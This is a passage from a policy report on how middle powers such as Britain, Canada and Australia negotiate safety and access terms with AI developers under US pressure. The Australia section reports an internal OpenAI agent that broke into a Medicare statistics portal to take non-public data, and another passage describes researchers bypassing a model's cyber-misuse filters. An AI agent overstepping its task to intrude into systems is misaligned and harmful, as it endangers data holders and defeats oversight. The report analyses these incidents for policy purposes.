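Canada's agreement with Cohere is similar. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) presents it as a way to build up the country's AI industry and the government's own AI services. A spokesperson for the AI minister told The Logic that Ottawa would "explore what's possible" with Cohere's technology (*Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools*), and the government committed no money. The separate June partnership covers research and safety, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. Canada obtained specific promises on jobs and computing only in October 2026, when it agreed to buy shares.

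Singapore chose safety as the subject of its memorandum with Anthropic. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) found no investment figure or headcount for the office Anthropic opened there. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chile's agreement with OpenAI covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups, with the details to follow.

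Japan, South Korea and Greece each signed an agreement in autumn 2025 that focused on a single subject. Anthropic agreed to work with Japan's AI Safety Institute on ways to evaluate models. OpenAI and South Korea's science ministry agreed to look at sites for data centres outside the Seoul region, and Greece arranged a trial of ChatGPT in secondary schools. Only the Japanese agreement was mainly about safety, and Anthropic made it with a testing body rather than a ministry responsible for economic growth.

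Testing bodies may have obtained better safety terms than ministers did. The AI Security Institute (AISI) signed its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, according to its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The memorandum includes shared data and joint publications, and one of the first research subjects is whether people can spot dangerous intentions by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let American government scientists test its models before release and said it had signed a similar agreement with AISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. AISI's testing agreements remain unpublished, so the count above may miss its best safety terms.

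### What the companies delivered

The clearest result of the memorandum with Anthropic is work on an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic says DSIT has since chosen it to help build and pilot the assistant, which will start by helping people find work and training. Besides providing Britain with a useful service, the project gives Anthropic a prominent customer.

OpenAI has delivered less. It paused Stargate UK nine months after signing its memorandum, and AISI had already begun helping it with ChatGPT Agent's safeguards two months before the signing.

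The hardest test of these agreements came in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, nineteen months after agreeing in a memorandum with Britain that its research with the institute would continue. Anthropic could argue that it had kept the agreement, since research can continue without access to one particular model. Even if it had broken the agreement, the memorandum gave Britain no remedy.

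Google's promise is also hard to check. Whether AISI had "priority" access to Gemini 4 Argon depends on who else had the model and when, and the memorandum doesn't define "priority".

### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada got several concessions from OpenAI within weeks of a mass killing. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the account did not show a credible and imminent threat. The public learned this from press reports ten days after the shooting.

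Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that he was disappointed they had offered no substantial new measures. Two days later, OpenAI wrote to him that it had loosened its criteria for alerting the police and would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

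These terms could improve safety, because police might be able to stop an attack if OpenAI tells them about it in time. They required little of OpenAI, which already had staff reviewing dangerous accounts. The disadvantage for users is that looser criteria mean police will receive more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI can change the criteria again without Canada's permission, and no other developer has to adopt them.

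Solomon then tried to get more from Anthropic. He told the Senate of Canada that he had met the company's leaders to discuss how it escalates warnings and protects children. At the same meeting he discussed Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in their own software. *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (Boynton, 2026) reports that Canada had joined by June. Canada probably needed that access, but a minister asking a company for its best model is in a poor position to threaten it.

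The shooting did not quickly lead to a general duty on developers. At the end of July, Schwab and colleagues could still find no Canadian provision on incident reporting.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's case concerned the behaviour of an AI system rather than its user. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and took public and non-public data, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

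OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for security tips. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's agencies were therefore responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI's delay of about a month was much longer.

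Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, which Altman had declined to attend. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said OpenAI would immediately notify anyone affected by a breach and keep them informed, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and add monitoring when it trains new models. The extra monitoring could do the most for safety, because it applies before a model reaches the public. But OpenAI might well have added it without pressure from Australia, since its agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The promise of immediate notice addresses Australia's complaint much more directly.

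OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently decide whether to tell anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This was an easy concession because reporting a breach is a small burden compared with delaying a model, and a law would bind their competitors too.

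On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and promised an AI safety regulator. It would use financial penalties to enforce standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and tell the government quickly when a model acts against its developer's intentions. CNA adds that the regulator would evaluate models itself.

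Albanese described mandatory reporting as settled, but the review he was responding to recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, and companies that report promptly may get some protection under the new law.

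Australia's memorandum with Anthropic was five months old when the government learned of the breach. The memorandum has no clause on reporting incidents, so it would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone if the company's own agent had broken into the portal instead.

### How long does an incident help?

After an incident, both governments obtained safety terms more specific than those in most of the memoranda. An incident makes a government's threat more believable because voters who are angry with a company will put up with more disruption to punish it. It also makes the company keener to settle, since every week of dispute brings more bad publicity. Australians were already wary of AI, with 44 per cent seeing it as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity in an August survey cited by The Straits Times.

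How quickly this advantage might fade can be illustrated with the earlier invented example of a developer that saw a 30 per cent chance of losing $300 million a year. In this case, we assume that an incident raises that chance to 70 per cent, and that the extra 40 points then halve every three months as attention moves elsewhere.

| Time since the incident | Chance that the government acts | Most costly term the developer would accept |
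|---|---|---|
| At once | 70% | $210 million |
| 3 months | 50% | $150 million |
| 6 months | 40% | $120 million |
| 12 months | 32.5% | $97.5 million |

On these figures, a government would have only about eleven days to get the developer to accept a term costing $200 million. Few governments could draft one that quickly, which helps explain why Canada and Australia first obtained cheap measures that the companies could announce themselves.

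A government can slow the decline by committing itself in public. Albanese would now look weak if he abandoned his regulator, which should make developers take the bill more seriously than a private warning. A second incident would also renew the pressure. But by the time parliament debates the bill, developers will have had months to lobby over what counts as an incident and how soon they must report it.

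Terms agreed after an incident also tend to address the harm that has just happened. Canada got better warnings about violent users, and Australia got faster notice of break-ins. Neither got a right to test models for biological risks, where waiting for an incident could lead to many deaths. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, complained that OpenAI's promises "came after the event and only when a parliament asked for them".

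### The case for and against soft agreements

Supporters of memoranda can point first to speed, since ministers can sign one without passing a law. Australia's parliament, by contrast, will not see a bill until months after the breach. A voluntary agreement can also cover things that a middle power's law can't easily reach, such as an unreleased model on a server in California. Canadian law, for example, could not have forced Anthropic to let Canada into Project Glasswing. Finally, a voluntary agreement can preserve the trust that AISI's work with developers' engineers depends on.

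These are good arguments for the agreements that give testers access to models, but weaker ones for the memoranda that ministers signed, since most of the cooperation with AISI began earlier and took place under separate arrangements. A memorandum might still help by showing a company's staff that their chief executive supports the work.

Critics object that ministers publicly endorse a company in exchange for promises nobody can enforce. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the British deal with OpenAI "nebulous and non-committal". It also suggested that OpenAI would benefit if regulators came to depend on its tools, because they might then favour the company when making policy.

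That danger grows as governments build services on these models. Before its memorandum with OpenAI, the British government was already using the company's GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. If millions of people rely on the GOV.UK assistant to find work, a minister who wants to block Anthropic's models will first have to replace the assistant.

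Using several suppliers reduces a government's dependence on any one of them. Redbox, a tool that summarises documents for civil servants, let them choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. A ministry could therefore drop one company without losing the tool, although all three are American. Chatham House warns that dependence can still grow unnoticed through a supplier's data formats, its software interfaces and the habits of staff trained on its products.

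Chatham House recommends formal agreements that specify each side's obligations, guarantee access and state when either side may suspend the arrangement. It also advises governments to set aside money and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance, so that they can switch quickly. A formal agreement would take longer to negotiate, and a developer would want something in return.

Britain could make some progress by defining the terms in its existing agreements. For example, it could define "priority technical access" as access at least four weeks before the first outside customer, and AISI could publish the dates. Google's memorandum expires around December 2028, so ministers could ask for these changes then. The other three have no end date, so ministers would have to reopen them.

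## How does pressure from the United States limit its allies?

When an allied government makes demands of OpenAI or Anthropic, the US government may respond by imposing tariffs or visa bans, casting doubt on its military support, or limiting access to the technology itself. The ally then has more to lose by carrying out a threat against the developer. US pressure can also give the developer a reason to refuse terms it would otherwise have accepted.

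The invented government that valued a testing agreement at $120 million a year can believably threaten to block the developer's model if blocking it would cost $40 million. But if blocking the model also brings a 25 per cent chance of American tariffs that would cost the country $400 million, the expected cost rises to $140 million. That is more than the agreement is worth, so the developer can ignore the threat. Any chance of tariffs above 20 per cent has the same effect, and a developer can try to raise that chance by complaining to American trade negotiators.

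American pressure can also change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, the developer accepted a safety term costing $50 million a year because refusing had an expected cost of $90 million. If accepting also brought a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion in business with the American government, its expected cost would rise to $150 million, and the developer would refuse.

### Tariffs, taxes and visas

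Canada announced on 29 June 2025 that it would repeal its tax on large technology companies, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax was 3 per cent of the companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June, and Canada's parliamentary budget officer had estimated that it would raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent, and in October he broke off the talks again over an advertisement by the province of Ontario. Canada gained very little from the concession, though it may have had no better choice, since it sells about three-quarters of its exports to the United States.

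The EU has conceded less. On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission replied that it had a sovereign right to regulate, and on 5 September it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

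On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Eleven days later the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named SAP, Siemens, Spotify and Mistral among the possible targets. Mistral's inclusion gave French ministers another reason to hesitate before supporting strict enforcement against OpenAI or Google. The Commission still ordered Meta in June 2026 to open WhatsApp to rival assistants.

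The State Department followed with visa bans on 23 December, barring five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen digital policy, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. European governments protested, and the EU did not change its laws. The bans may still have some effect on officials who enforce those laws, because a visa ban affects one person and her career rather than a whole economy, as a tariff does.

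Britain came under pressure in the same month, when the United States suspended work on a technology partnership the two countries had signed in September. American officials were unhappy with Britain's digital services tax and food standards, among other things. ECFR cites American demands for trade and regulatory concessions as a sign that even this close relationship had begun to erode. Britain did not immediately drop the tax, which it had collected since 2020.

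These cases suggest that Washington finds it easier to stop a measure before it starts than to undo one already in force. Canada had not yet collected its tax, whereas Britain and the EU were defending established measures. India is a counterexample, since it abolished a nine-year-old tax on online advertising in April 2025 while trying to avoid American tariffs. If the pattern holds, Britain's proposed frontier AI law would be more exposed to American pressure than the EU's existing one.

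Trump's threats also now take longer to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them. He can use other laws, but the one best suited to punishing a country's digital rules requires an investigation first. An ally would therefore have some warning and time to negotiate before a lasting tariff took effect.

### What delayed the AI Act?

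Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The rules for systems such as hiring software moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Late standards and pressure from European companies are at least as plausible causes of the delay as the American pressure that critics often blame.

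Late standards are the best-documented reason for the delay. The Commission had asked European standards bodies to write the technical details by April 2025, but they were still working on them in 2026. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Without a delay, companies would have had to meet the rules before they had detailed instructions for doing so.

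European companies had also lobbied hard for a delay. In July 2025, more than forty chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly ruled one out. In September, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause, as some national leaders already had. The Commission proposed the delay in November.

American officials were applying pressure in the same months, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. But the delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which American developers would have most wanted postponed. The postponed rules matter a great deal to European makers of machinery and medical equipment, although American companies that sell hiring and credit-scoring software also gained.

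The delay would therefore probably have happened without any pressure from Washington. It is much harder to establish from public documents whether that pressure made the delay longer or made reluctant governments more willing to agree. The Commission has reason to deny that it gave in, and American officials have reason to claim that it did.

### The June 2026 export directive

US tariffs make it more expensive for allies to regulate an AI developer. In June 2026, the US government used a different power to stop a developer from serving any foreigners.

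The month had begun well for the allies. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most powerful models before release. That day Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, covering governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). Anthropic also offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

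On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

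The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. A White House official said that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the White House's requests and the first warning all came that day.

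Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

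The US directive was formally a licence requirement, but many reports called it a ban, and it worked as one because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available, but some businesses that had built the new ones into their work had to stop in the middle of a task. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

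Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One of its regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain the item.

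The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why these controls were new. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which implies that the department did not already have it. The department had also used a rule about particular countries to require licences worldwide.

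Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned Lutnick's authority and evidence in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether his department had consulted other agencies first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the department had not consulted them and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

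Close allies got no special treatment. A January 2025 rule from Joe Biden's administration gave eighteen of them preferential access to chips and model weights, but Donald Trump's administration rescinded it before most of it took effect. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied for an exemption after the June order. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and the German broadcaster DW says Washington rejected the request. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit that week but did not discuss the order with them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

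### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Anthropic announced that day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public everywhere regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. But Anthropic said it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, and foreign organisations that wanted that model still depended on talks between the company and Washington.

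Anthropic made several concessions during those eighteen days. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. It promised American evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with help from its engineers. It also promised quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for government tests. Some of this was already happening, and none of it is law. Even so, these terms are more specific than those in any of Britain's memoranda with developers, and Washington got them by showing that it would shut a product down.

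OpenAI faced the same pressure, although the government published no order. On 26 June the company released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a request. "Request" is probably the more accurate word, but the request carried a good deal of weight because a rival had lost its best product two weeks earlier. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved each customer.

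OpenAI said publicly that this should not become normal practice because it kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The Commerce Department approved a wider release after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, had run more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The models went on general sale on 9 July.

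### Promises a developer cannot keep

A few days after Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU, the company became legally unable to honour the offer. American companies have to obey American orders whatever they have promised abroad, so a stricter contract would not have helped. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes that Europeans can hardly expect consistent commitments from these companies. The same problem arose later, in September, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers.

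An ally should value a developer's promise of testing at less than its face value, because Washington may prevent the testing. If the chance of that is 25 per cent each year, an agreement otherwise worth $120 million is worth $90 million. A government that would lose $100 million by blocking the developer's model then has no reason to carry out its threat to do so.

Some safety terms are less exposed to US pressure than others. Washington can easily stop a company from giving foreigners a model, but it has little reason to stop the company from guarding its weights, publishing a risk report or telling another country about a break-in, none of which requires sending the model abroad. Completed testing is also safe from this pressure. AISI had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order could not undo AISI's findings.

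### Washington's case

American officials argue that foreign digital rules single out American companies. By 2024 the EU had named seven "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, and five were American. EU regulators can base fines on worldwide turnover, including US sales, and European politicians have few voters who work for these companies. Defenders of the rules usually reply that they apply by size and that the largest companies happen to be American. China's ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking are also gatekeepers.

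The United States has a stronger case against its allies' taxes and competition rules than against their safety testing. It also asks developers for access to models before release, so it can hardly call the same request from Britain unfair in principle. It could fairly object, however, if twenty governments each demanded a separate test.

The US security argument deserves more sympathy than allies gave it in June. US officials feared that Russian or Chinese services could use these models to find weaknesses in software, according to DW. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than all but the most skilled human experts. A government that wants the power to halt dangerous releases, which a committee of British MPs supports, can't object in principle when another government uses that power. Anthropic also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process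 set out in law.

The public evidence for this order was weak. Anthropic tested older models and found that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could reproduce the one attack. Those tests are the company's own, and officials may have had classified information. But if the results are right, the order kept Fable 5 from British hospitals and banks without denying much to a hostile intelligence service.

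### How allies can defend themselves

The EU's main legal defence is its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to change a decision by the EU or one of its members. The Commission investigates for up to four months, and national governments then vote on whether there has been coercion. Such a finding requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts or weaker protection for intellectual property.

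The American threat to punish SAP and Mistral unless Brussels changed how it treats American companies closely fits the definition of economic coercion in the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. Yet the EU does not appear to have ever used the instrument. Many members depend on American troops and weapons, and Ireland depends heavily on American companies. Restricting American cloud or AI services would also hurt European users. The EU can still hope that threatening to use the instrument will deter Washington. In January 2026 Emmanuel Macron called for its use after Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. Trump withdrew the tariff threat within days, but financial markets had fallen and he had held talks with NATO's secretary-general, so the instrument can't be given much credit.

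The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would be a poor answer to an order like the one in June. Lutnick did not ask Europe to change any policy, so the EU would struggle to prove coercion, and the four-month investigation could take several times as long as the order lasted. Courts are also slow. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the controls ended within three weeks. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services to them. That promise might make Washington more cautious, but it would not keep a service running while the case was pending.

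Building a substitute takes longer still. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares frontier AI with satellite navigation, where Europe, though a close ally, built its own system, Galileo, because Washington might deny it access to GPS. Unlike a navigation satellite, which works for many years, a frontier model falls behind within months.

The June order also took Fable 5 away from American companies because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the order. If developers learn to check their customers' nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and far fewer people in the United States would have a reason to object.

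## Should middle powers bargain for safety terms or for access?

A government that could suddenly lose access to the best models may prefer to use its leverage to keep it. Some writers still want middle powers to make developers accept testing, while others want them to secure a reliable supply of AI and stop trying to control how American companies build it.

### Leicht's case for access

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) argues that foreign governments can no longer influence how American companies develop AI. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is well designed but doubts it adds much to California's law. If a European rule became a real burden, a developer could ask Washington for help. Leicht also thinks such rules work best when few politicians are watching, as with the early spread of European privacy law. AI is now too prominent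 for that, and he expects even a Democratic administration to object.

In his view, trying to influence American development also does harm. It lets opponents in the United States dismiss AI safety as a European idea. It also leads ministers in middle powers to believe that safety campaigners would use the country's scarce influence on a global cause, so they stop listening to them on other subjects. This part of the argument rests mostly on his reading of the political mood, so it is hard to check. He would rather campaigners worked on problems that middle powers can address themselves, such as defending against AI-assisted crime and keeping some AI profits at home.

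Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three ways in which a country's supply of AI could fail. A developer could raise its prices or supply a weaker model, so the country needs to be able to switch suppliers. Computing power could run short, and the developer might serve American customers first. Countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, so Leicht suggests drawing on data centres in several countries. Finally, the exporting country could cut off access. A government could then run its most sensitive work on secure machines at home and fall back on a weaker model from an ally, such as Mistral's. Leicht wants governments to negotiate national agreements that cover both their own use of AI and their companies' contracts.

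Washington would need a reason to allow this. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* proposes that middle powers offer things that become more valuable as intelligence gets cheaper, including factories, robots and industrial data. If AI makes factories much more productive, the United States would gain from having German and Japanese industry on its side in its competition with China.

The June 2026 export directive weakened that argument. In *The Moonshot*, written that weekend, Leicht (2026) concluded that no "interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration". He still considers access deals the best option, but no longer expects them to work in every case. He thinks a country that wants real independence will need its own frontier model if frontier models prove decisive and Washington stays unreliable. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with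 Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) rejects the access strategy altogether because she thinks tying European industry to American developers would deepen Europe's dependence on them.

### A common condition for market entry

In a Project Syndicate commentary, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers jointly set safety conditions for access to their markets. Companies that want to sell in any participating country would have to pass safety tests before releasing a model and accept independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The group could include the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. Its members would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and prepare common limits on frontier development for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

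When countries combine their markets, a developer stands to lose more sales and has fewer places to replace them. Anthropic was earning about $10.8 billion a year outside the United States in early 2026, if the foreign share of its revenue held steady. Suppose one country provides a twentieth of that, and Anthropic could replace 40 per cent of the lost sales elsewhere. If Anthropic saw a 5 per cent chance that the country would shut it out, its expected loss would be about $16 million a year. At the same 5 per cent chance, a coalition that provided two-thirds of the foreign revenue, with only 20 per cent of it replaceable, would raise the expected loss to $288 million a year. Most of the testing and auditing that AISI and private firms do now would cost a developer far less than that.

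A policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa made the same point about Canada, saying "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney alone called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Another speaker said some employees of American developers wanted middle powers to step in, but this was second-hand, and the meeting's rules kept the speaker anonymous.

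The governments behind September's Call for Control have already asked for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc reported, but they did not make testing a condition of sale. India and Japan, two of the largest markets on LaForge and Orr's list, had not signed even that appeal when it was published. ECFR cites the same two countries as evidence that most middle powers care more about innovation than joint regulation.

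### Strategies for different futures

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that the right strategy depends on how fast the best models will improve and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between those models and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Nobody can yet know either. These two unknowns give four scenarios, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

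In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and a few American companies pull far ahead because they have the most computing power and can stop rivals from copying their models or training weaker ones on their outputs. As the models become more useful for warfare and cyberattacks, Washington restricts who can have them. The Carnegie paper advises middle powers to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. According to the paper, such a position is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

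The pace of progress and the size of the gap also affect what a government should ask for. With fast progress and a small gap, cheap copies soon follow each new model, so a guarantee of access is worth little. A safety term that binds one developer also loses much of its value within months. With slow progress and a large gap, the best model stays ahead for longer, so a supply guarantee and a thorough test are both more worthwhile. With slow progress and a small gap, a government can switch suppliers easily and has time to legislate. The case for putting access first is therefore strongest when the gap is large. But a large gap also strengthens the case for safety terms, because governments can more easily reduce risk by testing a handful of companies.

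### Shared capacity and a choice of suppliers

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, proposes "modular sovereignty" as a way for middle powers to rely less on either superpower. Countries would share the expensive parts of AI, such as computing power and large training runs, and build their own applications on top. The proposal focuses on AI for critical systems such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where customers may pay more for a supplier under a jurisdiction they trust.

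The plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings acknowledges that the most plausible European funds amount to tens of billions. The plan would cover part of the gap through public purchasing. EU authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, so even a small share could give new suppliers a dependable income.

ECFR, which also wants middle powers to pool resources, treats guaranteed access to frontier models as the first goal. It warns that a country relying on a special relationship with the United States or China could face coercion. Chatham House notes that a country aligned with one superpower may have to adopt that superpower's standards and rules even when it would prefer others. A country that gives up safety terms in return for access might therefore find them harder to obtain later.

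### Could chip suppliers use their position?

Middle powers control several steps in making AI chips. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German companies for mirrors and lasers. Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and most of the light-sensitive chemicals. Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips, according to Akimitsu, and its largest chipmaker, TSMC, does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins them to memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American company Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

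These companies sell mostly to chipmakers and chip designers, so an export ban would take time to reach an AI developer. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from exporting new machines, chipmakers would keep producing with the ones they had, and developers might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would take effect sooner. South Korea could probably act fastest, because Nvidia can't finish its main AI processors without the memory. But data centres already in operation would keep running, so a ban would delay future models but wouldn't stop a dangerous one already in use.

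The ban would immediately hurt the country imposing it. Semiconductors made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, and the ban would cut off some of its companies' best customers. Leicht calls this use of the supply chain "economically suicidal". Brookings expects Washington to respond even to a cautious middle-power project, perhaps by restricting sales of AI processors, imposing tariffs on chips or using security ties to apply pressure. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology, and ASML makes the light source, a crucial part of its machines, in San Diego. Taiwan and South Korea have an even stronger reason for caution because they depend on the United States for their defence.

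Japanese companies supply essential materials for chips, but Japan also depends on foreign processors. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 from Nvidia. Brookings therefore advises against threatening to withhold chip supplies, though it hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint.

A promise to keep supplying chips is more believable than a threat to stop. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps providing frontier AI. Both sides would gain from keeping the deal at first, but the United States might abandon it if it became powerful enough to manage without its allies. To guard against this, Forethought suggests a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, but any American government would be unlikely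 to accept this.

Middle powers can use chip supplies to bargain for access more effectively than for most safety terms. Washington can stop a developer from serving an ally, so a deal with Washington addresses that risk directly. Even with such a deal, a testing agreement would still need the developer's cooperation.

### Would a coalition hold?

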